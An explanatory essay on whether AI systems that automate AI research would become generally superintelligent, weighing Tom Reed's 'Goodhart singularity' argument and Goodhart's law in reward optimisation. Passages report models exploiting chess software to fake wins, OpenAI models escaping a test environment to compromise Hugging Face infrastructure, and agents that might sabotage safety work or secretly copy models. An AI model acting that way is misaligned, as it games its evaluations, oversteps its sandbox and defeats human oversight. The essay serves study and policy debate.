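# Automated AI research, real-world feedback and the "Goodhart singularity"

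## What is the disagreement about?

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The leading AI companies are working towards it, and by late 2026 their systems already do a good part of the job. According to an old argument, such systems would build better successors, which would build better ones still, at a growing pace. Some people in the field expect this loop to end quickly in general superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including medicine, military planning and running a company. Others think that a loop running inside a data centre would mostly produce systems that do well on the tests available there. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, the essayist Tom Reed (2026) named this second outcome by joining "singularity",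 a common term for runaway AI progress, to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

### How a model is made

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, goes through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) works through an enormous body of text and other data, predicting each fragment of a word from the fragments before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the fragment that actually came next, so it is large when that probability was low and close to zero when it was high. The training program then adjusts the numbers to reduce the average penalty, which researchers call the loss. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models,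 describes the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

A raw model can continue almost any document plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, usually many times, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. For code and mathematics, the score can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer or action is correct, such as a suite of tests for a program or a proof checker that checks each line of an argument. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits RL against verifiers with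 a number of the past year's improvements, particularly in those two subjects.

A verifier needs something to check, so AI companies build or buy RL environments, which are constructed tasks, each with a setting, tools and a way of scoring. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, the purchase of a foreign company largely with borrowed money. A data supplier hires someone who has done such deals to design a mock data room, the spreadsheets and the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of environments like this, and each one takes a lot of work to build. Reed, drawing on an account by the supplier Mechanize, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment that patches a single observed failure in a frontier model.

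All this labour is necessary because current models have poor sample efficiency, which means they need much more data than a person does to reach a given level of skill at something new. There is little dispute about this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the fullest reply to arguments like Reed's, accepts it and predicts that AI systems will still have this weakness when they match humans at AI research, and for some time afterwards.

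### What AI researchers do, and how much of it AI now does

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into two jobs that overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, look for bugs, build simulated environments and collect data.

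A lot of AI research is unglamorous. In *Import AI 455*, a newsletter issue from May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that researchers usually take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, find an engineering fix, and then make it bigger again. Many of the component tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, would take a person a few hours. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer (the network design behind current frontier models), arrive years apart. Clark concludes that AI systems could advance AI without being especially inventive, though more slowly than if they were.

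The companies have begun to publish figures on how far they have automated AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic admits that lines of code are a crude measure. In September it published a more direct one in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which grades research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Claude also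 did the grading, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact percentage.

OpenAI's figures also support this. Its median researcher spent almost nothing per day on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. This spending shows heavy use but gives little evidence of how useful the agents are. On usefulness, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

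In mid-2026, the work still left to people in AI research was mostly choosing which goals to pursue. Anthropic found that Claude could match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its ability to judge which goals were worth pursuing.

### From Good's machine to the present claim

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned in a passage that Salvaggio quotes, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

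Good's argument assumes a machine that is better than everyone at everything before the explosion starts. Later versions assume much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", proposed that a "seed AI" able to improve itself would be enough to start the explosion. The current version starts from a system that matches people in one profession, AI research. Its proponents expect broader abilities to follow, so they have to argue for the generality that Good assumed.

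The present claim depends on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so even if AI does all the work, progress accelerates only if each gain in the AI's research ability more than makes up for the added difficulty. A 2025 study from Forethought, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the research effort behind it had grown. It found that the software had probably improved faster than the effort had grown, which in its model means that progress would accelerate.

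Companies and their founders now consider some form of automated AI research a real possibility. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Clark estimates a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The disagreement is over Anthropic's further expectation that systems capable of automated AI research will have skills that "would transfer to the rest of science".

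### Three questions in one

Arguments about the intelligence explosion tend to conflate three questions: whether AI research speeds up when AI systems do it, whether the resulting model is good at everything else, and how soon it gets there. Someone can expect a speed-up and still doubt that the resulting model could run a hospital.

Toner and colleagues encountered this split at a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy specialists in July 2025. A system that automates AI research has to write code, process data, design experiments and manage computing resources. Some participants found it self-evident that a system this capable would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to fall well short in each new field until someone had paid to gather data for that field. The answer depends heavily on sample efficiency, because a system that can learn a job from a handful of examples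 does not need to know the job before it is deployed. It also depends heavily on how much a field relies on trial and error, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can sensibly design the next.

Forethought divides the future into similar stages. First, AI systems catch up with human AI researchers. The software intelligence explosion then takes place inside a data centre. Finally, AI is broadly deployed, meaning that people and firms outside the laboratory use it, and it learns thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs. Forethought concedes that during the explosion, ability at remote economic tasks may grow much more slowly than research ability. This concession is significant because it means Reed and Forethought could agree that the first system to emerge would be brilliant at AI research and unpractised at most other work, and disagree only about how long it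 would stay that way.

A shortage of computing power could also stall the research, but that objection is separate from the question of what a system can learn in isolation, and Reed sets it aside.

Forecasters mean different things by "rapid". The shortest timeline is in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, where the full automation of coding leads within one year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task", in the line that Reed quotes. Kokotajlo's view has changed little. In a November 2026 podcast debate, which the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he expected superintelligence in 2027. His opponent, the AI researcher Ege Erdil, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, but put the chance of an explosion producing AI more competent than any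 human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Forethought is closer to Kokotajlo. It describes an explosion that fits many years of progress into one, after which AI takes about another year to learn most of the work in competitive industries.

Reed gives no date. He expects putting AI to work in the economy to be slow and expensive, with one line of work following another, which suggests many years. But he also thinks the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in fifty years, so he disagrees about when and how the change will happen, not whether it will.

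### Who holds what

On one side, Forethought, the researcher David Rein and *AI 2027* expect broad ability to follow soon after the automation of AI research, without a long wait while AI spreads through the economy. Forethought thinks the automated researchers would use their speed and numbers to find a far more sample-efficient learning algorithm. A model trained for one job may be hopeless at another, but a good learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into skill, could learn either, and the data it needed would take only months to gather. Forethought expects data shortages to slow the intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

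Reed disagrees with them and holds that automating AI research is not sufficient. He accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but he denies that a data centre of geniuses, cut off from most of the economy, will work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a very large company. He argues that skill at most things takes practice, and that the problems to practise on come only from the outside world. He credits earlier versions of this view to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who warns against treating AI companies as "a black box separate from the world", and to Patel, who wrote that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed".

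Patel now only partly belongs on this side. In June 2025 he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more training data. He said the models lacked continual learning, meaning they couldn't retain what they learned on the job. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid advance in mathematics did much to persuade him. His opinion of current systems has changed less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published later that month, Patel (2026) still called them worse than humans at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can't be his video editor, even though it can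 solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

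## Why might automated research need the outside world?

Reed published his essay on 7 May 2026. According to his Lawfare biography, he co-hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and used to work at GovAI, an AI policy research group, and at the UK's AI Security Institute. He warns readers that his claims are bombastic and often flippant. Reed suspected that an intelligence explosion faced another obstacle besides scarce computing power and diminishing returns, one that nobody had properly set out. A reader had already raised the worry in March 2025, in a comment on *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, expecting AI software to run into Goodhart's law if no humans were evaluating it.

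Reed turned the worry into an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is impossible to get good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency cannot fix this, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist at all.
4. Simulations and synthetic data (training data that AI systems make themselves) cannot fix it either.
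5. Therefore, in most fields other than coding, the data needed for superintelligence will become available only as people and firms put AI to work throughout the economy.

### Why practice matters

Reed's main evidence that models need practice is how uneven their abilities are. A model can be superb at one task and hopeless at another that looks easier, which people in the field call jaggedness. Reed gives the example of a system that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is nowhere near able to practise law and keeps losing at tic-tac-toe. If models were accumulating a single general intelligence, we would expect their abilities to rise roughly together. Reed thinks they instead get good at whatever their training lets them practise, much as a law firm's senior partner outperforms its trainees. He sees no reason for this to stop once AI does the AI research. He proposes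 a "Toner's Law", named after the policy researcher Helen Toner, which holds that jaggedness will last longer than we expect, even after we allow for this.

The way companies now train models suggests the same thing. Reed quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says each increase in scale used to bring "bundles of capabilities", whereas now "we put in the work to unlock each one". If an engineer has to spend a week building an RL environment for each failure, getting from coding to everything else will probably take a long time.

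This evidence would count for much less if reinforcement learning on a few kinds of task made models better at many others. Reed admits that it might, but he argues that companies had been training this way for well over a year and should have been able to demonstrate broad gains by then. His argument relies on the absence of such demonstrations, so newer experiments could overturn it.

### Text about a task and text that is the task

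People have written something about almost every occupation. Reed argues that AI companies still lack the right kind of data, because most of this text describes a task, comments on it or gives advice about it, without recording the steps that someone took to do it.

Computer code is different because a program is itself text. GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, holds finished work and usually the changes that led up to it, so a model that learns to predict the next line of a program is learning to write programs. Reed doubts that a model would learn to become president even if it could perfectly predict the next line of a president's biography, since it would be learning to write biographies. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning a start-up's second large round of investment. He gives this difference as one of several reasons why AI got good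 at coding before most other work.

Reed makes the same point with AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. It could improve because every game had a result, and it could adjust its play towards whatever won. He says that training a language model for most tasks is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary. Such a system would learn which moves commentators praise and how they phrase their praise, but losing a game would never correct it.

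Something similar happens with Dominion, a popular game with plenty of strategy advice online. Reed reports that Claude writes compellingly about Dominion but isn't great at the game. He attributes this to training that rewards good-looking advice, whether or not the strategy would win.

Dominion shows that reading about a game is a poor substitute for playing it, but not that a model needs feedback from outside the data centre to improve. The rules are fixed and a computer can apply them, so a company that cared about Dominion could have a model play millions of games against itself. Self-play is harder to apply to Reed's other example, drone design. He is fairly confident that no AI company has data that would help much in judging which of several drone designs would be most useful to Ukraine's war effort. He accepts that current AI could help engineers design drones better and faster,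 but he doubts that a future Claude could design a superior drone from start to finish without talking to someone at the front or seeing its first prototypes crash. The best design depends on the enemy, the weather and the soldiers who have to fly the drone, and no fixed set of rules covers these.

Reed expects people to reply that future models will need less data. He is sceptical of the industry's record on this, but his main objection is that a model that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing without examples. He illustrates how much today's coding models depend on existing data by asking how good they would be if the internet had never existed and companies had only their present staff and chips. He guesses that progress would have been very painful and taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations are still in the position coding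 would have been in without the internet.

"No examples" is an exaggeration for many of them. Hospitals keep records, courts publish judgments, and firms store years of emails and spreadsheets. Reed allows for this when he adds that the data does not exist "at least not in a form" that companies can readily feed to their models. But this qualification weakens the argument, because what a model can use depends on how well it learns. A person can learn from a messy archive or a colleague's half-finished spreadsheet, and a better learning algorithm might too. Sample efficiency therefore matters wherever there is something to learn from.

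### Why not simulate the practice?

Reed gives two reasons for doubting that AI systems could supply the missing practice themselves. First, they would have trouble knowing whether the practice was working, because they would have only test scores to go by, and scores may rise without any improvement in skill. Second, some of the facts they would need to simulate do not exist yet. For example, what customers will pay for emerges only as millions of people make choices in a market, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He calls this second reason more fundamental but more speculative, and says he isn't entirely sure he understands it well.

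He illustrates the problem with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He rarely plays it, and he spends the weeks before a game reading strategy threads and planning every round in a document. About five minutes into the game, his plans no longer predict what happens. He expects the plans of an AI that has spent a year improving itself in isolation to fail in a similar way when it leaves the data centre.

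### Exceptions and concessions

Reed's conclusion is less absolute than the numbered version suggests. He writes in a footnote that coding is a clear exception, because a company like Anthropic is its own customer. Its engineers use Claude for real work and can see where it fails without waiting for outsiders to adopt it. Reed says the same of some marketing, communications and legal work, and thinks such data could be a crucial resource for Google in particular.

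AI companies could also recreate parts of the economy themselves. For example, Anthropic could build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed thinks something like this may well happen. But it would be very expensive, and the intelligence explosion could go no faster than the company could set up and run these businesses. Companies could also build software that lets AI agents do more kinds of work through text, or agents that operate computers and eventually robots directly. Reed thinks these would help, but only once companies put the agents to work in the economy and persuaded customers to share the resulting data.

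So the argument requires contact with real work, which an AI company can get by selling its models, paying for recordings of it or doing the work itself. This is still a serious requirement, but meeting it is easier than waiting for AI to spread slowly through every small shop and school.

Reed also calls his claim about missing data partly a guess, and tells readers to trust the whole essay somewhat less because he would like it to be true. He still expects superintelligence, but later than people forecast and in a different form. He did not change the argument when he recorded the essay for his podcast in August 2026.

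### Bradley's black box and Patel's deployed explosion

Reed credits two writers with earlier versions of his view, but their claims differ slightly from his. Bradley's "black box" remark is about how to model an AI company. He denies that AI inside one could keep improving "with no outside dependencies". This counts against the assumption that a data centre can produce every ability by itself. It also counts a little against Reed's image of isolated geniuses, because real AI companies have customers, buy data and employ experts. Forethought relies on these outside connections when it says that automated researchers would have some real-world tasks to check their work on. Bradley commented on drafts of both essays.

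Reed credits Bradley with the further suggestion that work may change as AI takes it over. For example, once an AI system does the routine half of an accountant's job, the accountant's day changes, and earlier recordings of accountants become a worse guide to the remaining work. If this is common, AI companies could not collect all the data they need before deployment and would have to keep collecting it as the economy adjusted.

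Patel (2025) focused on models' lack of continual learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong, which would teach nobody to play. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

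Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" begins once that problem is solved. Copies of one model would do different jobs across the economy, learn from each, and combine what they learned, which human workers cannot do. A single system would in effect learn every job at once. Patel thought it might become a superintelligence "quite rapidly", even without further progress in algorithms.

This supports Reed less than it seems to. Patel agreed that AI could become superintelligent by working in the economy, but he expected the slow part to come earlier, while researchers were still trying to make models that learn as they work. After that, he thought, deployment could be fast, whereas for Reed it is the "laborious, painful and expensive" part.

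### Lacking a skill is different from learning it slowly

If all four premises are true, an AI system that has improved itself in isolation will be unable to run a hospital when it is first deployed. That doesn't mean it will take years to learn how. A doctor who starts at a new hospital doesn't know where anything is or which colleagues to trust, but she learns most of this within a month.

Suppose a job takes *n* examples to learn and the outside world supplies *f* examples a month. Gathering them takes *n*/*f* months. If the learner also has to go through *k* rounds of trial and error, one after another, each taking *d* months to produce a result, then learning the job also takes at least *k* × *d* months.

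Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system needs 10,000 examples to learn a job and gets 100 a month from a single workplace. Collecting them would take more than eight years. A thousand copies in a thousand such workplaces, sharing their data, would take about three days. But if learning the job also requires five successive six-month rounds of trial and error, even a million copies would need at least two and a half years.

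Reed's premises imply that the system has almost no examples on the first day, but not how many it will need, how fast they will arrive or how long each trial will last. His point that sample efficiency is useless without data stops applying once deployment begins, because the system then has some data to learn from. From then on, sample efficiency may matter more than anything else. Against Reed's opponents in Twilight Imperium, a player who could work out by the third round why the first two had gone wrong might not have been set back much by the ruined plans.

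The step from "unskilled" to "slow to learn" therefore depends on a premise missing from the numbered list. Reed gives it near the end of the essay, when he discusses continual learning. He considers the objection that automated researchers need not know everything before they leave the data centre, as long as they have invented an extremely good way of learning. He replies that they could not invent one in isolation, because they would need a diverse set of real problems, as evolution had, to tell whether one learning algorithm was better than another. If he is right, the system will leave the data centre with something like the poor sample efficiency of current models, and *n* will be large for every new job. If he is wrong, the system may still have to learn most jobs in the outside world, but it could learn many of them quickly. This is why Forethought concentrates on learning algorithms,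 not on trained models.

Reed gave this premise some further support in an interview for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. He said that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at coming up with new paradigms, meaning fundamentally new ways for models to learn. This judgement about research talent is separate from his point about missing test problems, since an automated researcher might have plenty of problems to test on and still lack an idea worth testing.

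In the same article Reed argued that gathering the data would be slow, even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions. He suspected that an AI company would need months of these recordings just to begin, that its first attempt to use them would fail, and that learning to train on this new kind of data would take longer still. Small delays like these could add several years to the process.

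Some of those delays do not depend on how well the AI learns, because people have to agree to wear the cameras and a chip takes time to pass through a factory. But a much better learning algorithm than today's might avoid the failed first attempt and the long search for a way to use the recordings. So part of the TSMC example relies on the same disputed premise about learning algorithms.

For some work, the speed of learning hardly matters. Transformer found both sides mostly agreed that AI would have to wait for experiments that must be run in sequence, and gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test. In the arithmetic above, *d* is very long for such medicines, and no learning algorithm shortens it. Reed's expectation of slow progress is most likely to hold for tasks of this kind, and much less likely to hold for tasks like video editing, where an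 editor can say within minutes whether a cut works.

### What Reed thinks governments and firms should do

Reed says that in 2024 and 2025, AI companies' safety frameworks moved from tracking whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own towards tracking whether it could automate AI research. Policy writers also became more interested in "internal deployment", the use of powerful models inside the companies that make them. Reed thinks this growing focus may well be misplaced. If most abilities come from working in the economy, the next phase of progress will involve finding customers and collecting data, and people outside the companies will be able to watch much of it.

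He also thinks that organisations with detailed records of real work have far more power than they realise. They could bargain with AI companies over access to those records, as Ukraine already does. Reed sees this as an opportunity for Europe, which has little chance of building superintelligence itself but has rich data from its long history of science and industry. Forethought expects many firms to make a deal eventually, because an AI company could offer more than a firm's expected future profits, perhaps paid in the AI company's shares. Even if that is right, the owners of the data would be in a strong position to negotiate the price.

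AI companies might prefer not to bargain. Reed suggests that Anthropic's or OpenAI's best strategy may be to enter one industry after another and run the business end to end, which would give them the data directly. He wants people to start thinking now about when that would be desirable.

The advice about data holders would make sense even if AI learned new jobs quickly, since AI would still need something to learn from. The advice to worry less about what happens inside AI companies depends on AI learning slowly, which the numbered premises do not establish, and on AI being fairly safe until it becomes general.

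### Dangerous without being general

There is good reason to doubt that second assumption, because Reed's own account implies that models can improve without outside help on any text task whose result a computer can check. A lot of hacking fits that description, since an AI company can copy the target software into its data centre, let a model attack it, and see whether the attack worked. An isolated loop of the kind Reed describes could therefore produce superhuman hackers long before a competent hospital manager.

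80,000 Hours, whose podcast Reed co-hosts, already describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as better at breaking into computers than any human alive. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Monitoring only how customers used OpenAI's products would have missed this. After a series of such failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting and "greater visibility into internal deployments", which is close to the opposite of Reed's advice.

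An AI that is skilled only at AI research could still do harm, even if it knew nothing about medicine or politics. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents, and that people would then find it harder to notice accidents, misuse or models with the wrong aims. The agents might sabotage safety work or secretly set up a copy of a model inside the company for dangerous purposes.

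Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a toddler with a gun can still kill someone. Reed named his law after Toner, but she warns in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that lasting jaggedness would not necessarily make progress slow or uneventful.

Reed's forecast about general ability could still be right. A system that can break into almost any computer might still be bad at running the factories, armies and alliances it would need to hold on to power, and his story about Twilight Imperium is a fair warning to anyone who assumes otherwise. He also acknowledges that most people who warn about advanced AI have reasons for concern other than a fast explosion. But governments have to prepare for harms far short of a takeover, and for the chance that he is wrong. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord likewise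 thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, but he considers it credible enough to justify preparing now, with measures that include a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

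## When does raising a score stop raising ability?

An AI system that does its own research has to decide which of its new models to keep, and inside a data centre it has to rely mostly on test scores. Reed doubts that this can work, because scores may rise when ability does not. This sometimes happens, but whether it would ruin a self-improving loop or only slow it down depends on the kind of error in the scores.

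### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. In AI, the measure is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the ability one wants. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) recalls the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent got points for passing checkpoints, so it kept circling to collect more points and never finished the race.

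David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law in 2018, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied them to language models. The mildest form is selection on noise. Every score is partly luck, so the top scorer among many candidates is probably both good and lucky, and will probably score lower next time.

Extreme values cause a different problem, because a pattern that holds over the usual range may break down outside it. If longer answers in the training data are usually better, an automatic grader may learn to reward length, and a model trained on that grader's scores will write answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

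Length can also mislead because it correlates with quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding a poor answer doesn't make it informative.

The last form is adversarial, where a model deliberately manipulates its own score. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. By 2025 models could do it. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a strong chess program. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win within the rules, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

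### Picking the best of many

Selection on noise is the easiest form to put numbers on. Suppose a loop produces many candidate models and keeps the one with the highest score. Each candidate's score is its ability plus an error. Both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error has nothing to do with the ability. For a candidate with score *s*, the expected ability is then

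*s* × (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of error).

Here the two variances are equal, so the expected ability is *s*/2. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version of this formula.

On average, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a score of about 3.5 and an ability of about 1.8. The highest-scoring of 10,000 has a score of about 5.4 and an ability of about 2.7. Half of the apparent gain is real however many candidates the loop tries, and trying more always helps. Selecting directly on ability would yield a candidate with an ability of about 2.5 from the 100 and 3.9 from the 10,000, so noise in the score reduces the selected candidate's ability by a little under a third.

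This result depends on how rare very large values are under the normal distribution. A score of 5.4 could come from an ability of 2.7 and an error of 2.7, or from an average ability and an error of 5.4. The even split is more than a thousand times more likely.

If the error is heavy-tailed, extreme errors are rare but much more common than under the bell curve. A bug in the scoring software could produce such errors by giving an absurdly high score to any program that triggered it. The table compares normally distributed errors with heavy-tailed errors of the same variance (a rescaled Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom).

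| Candidates tried | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's ability, normal error | Winner's score, heavy-tailed error | Winner's ability, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed error, searching more candidates makes the winning score rise sharply while the winner's ability falls. Among a million candidates, the winner almost always has an extremely large error, and its ability is close to that of a candidate picked at random.

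Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of ability and has a sufficiently heavier tail, and the loop keeps only candidates above a threshold that it raises further and further, their average ability falls back to the average of all candidates. They also prove that if the error is independent and its tail thins out fast enough, the average ability above the threshold rises without limit, as long as ability has no upper limit.

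Kwa and colleagues also checked which case was more realistic, using two open reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They used the models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and ran an optimisation method to search for texts with extremely high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, and the search found nothing extreme enough to matter. But they could search only a tiny part of all possible texts, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

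Many test scores can't be heavy-tailed, because nobody can score more than 100%. A cap like this prevents the disaster in the table, but it can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades shares. If its developers cap the reward for each trade, the system is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

The assumption that error is independent of ability is more doubtful, as they acknowledge. In a variation on one of their examples, a test scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, and luck affects only the scores of middling ones. The luck averages zero and has no heavy tail. But if its effect is large enough, the highest scores go to lucky middling candidates, and searching harder never finds an excellent one.

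### A true score that rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising against a learned grader, using models much smaller than today's. Human opinions are expensive to collect, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its comparisons between pairs of answers. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy, both by reinforcement learning and by generating up to 60,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They tracked how the large model's score changed as they did so.

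The large model's score, which counts as the true score here, rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. The amount of optimisation, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. When the researchers kept the best of many answers, the true score followed the curve

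*R* = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here α is the benefit of the first steps of optimisation, and β is how quickly the benefit shrinks. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the model is no better than when it started. For reinforcement learning, β log *d* replaces β*d*. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

Selection on well-behaved noise could not have caused the fall, because true ability would have kept rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to extreme values, meaning that as optimisation went on, the answers moved outside the range the proxy was trained to score.

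Developers often guard against this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original answers. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely if the error in the score is heavy-tailed. A model could answer normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an answer with a hugely inflated score. Its average reward would be enormous even though it had hardly moved from its original answers, and it would be no more useful than before.

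Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and asked how much the gain depends on the amount of feedback. Their judge had 70 billion adjustable numbers, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the amount of selection that gave the highest true score. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. This is also what their theory predicts, in which the gain can't exceed a constant times

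√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimisation achieves nothing without more feedback. Doubling the ceiling takes roughly the fourth power of the original number of comparisons, so a developer who started with a thousand would need about a trillion.

Reed can take some comfort that a fixed stock of outside judgments limits how much a loop can gain, and that raising the limit soon takes an absurd number of further judgments. But even 600 comparisons leave room for some gain, and the limit applies to graders that learn from preferences, which software tests don't. Aouad and colleagues add that optimising against a learned grader closely resembles picking the best of many normally distributed candidates on noisy evidence, so the simple example above is a better guide than it may look.

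Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They distinguish a benign regime, where more optimisation still helps, from a weak one, where it becomes useless, and a strong one, where it does harm. The regime seems to depend mainly on whether the error in the score or the true goal has the heavier tail. Nobody can write a formula for the true goal of a general-purpose AI, which is something like satisfying human wishes, so nobody can measure the tail of the error either. They argue that developers therefore can't know in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, and should limit it as a matter of principle.

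This is convincing for goals that nobody can measure even occasionally. But Gao and colleagues had access to the true score, so they could choose their best-of-many formula using data from up to 1,000 answers and then confirm that it correctly predicted the true score at 60,000. A company that regularly gets a few trustworthy outside judgments could also notice when its gains were shrinking, and stop. So a lot depends on how often a research loop can be checked against something better than its own tests.

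### Code that passes the tests

Reed's main evidence that scores mislead is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), which compares an automatic grader of code with the people it stands in for. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, and a model passes if its change to the code satisfies a set of tests. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes go into a project. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

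The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. With the same adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average about 24 percentage points below their scores from the automatic grader. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

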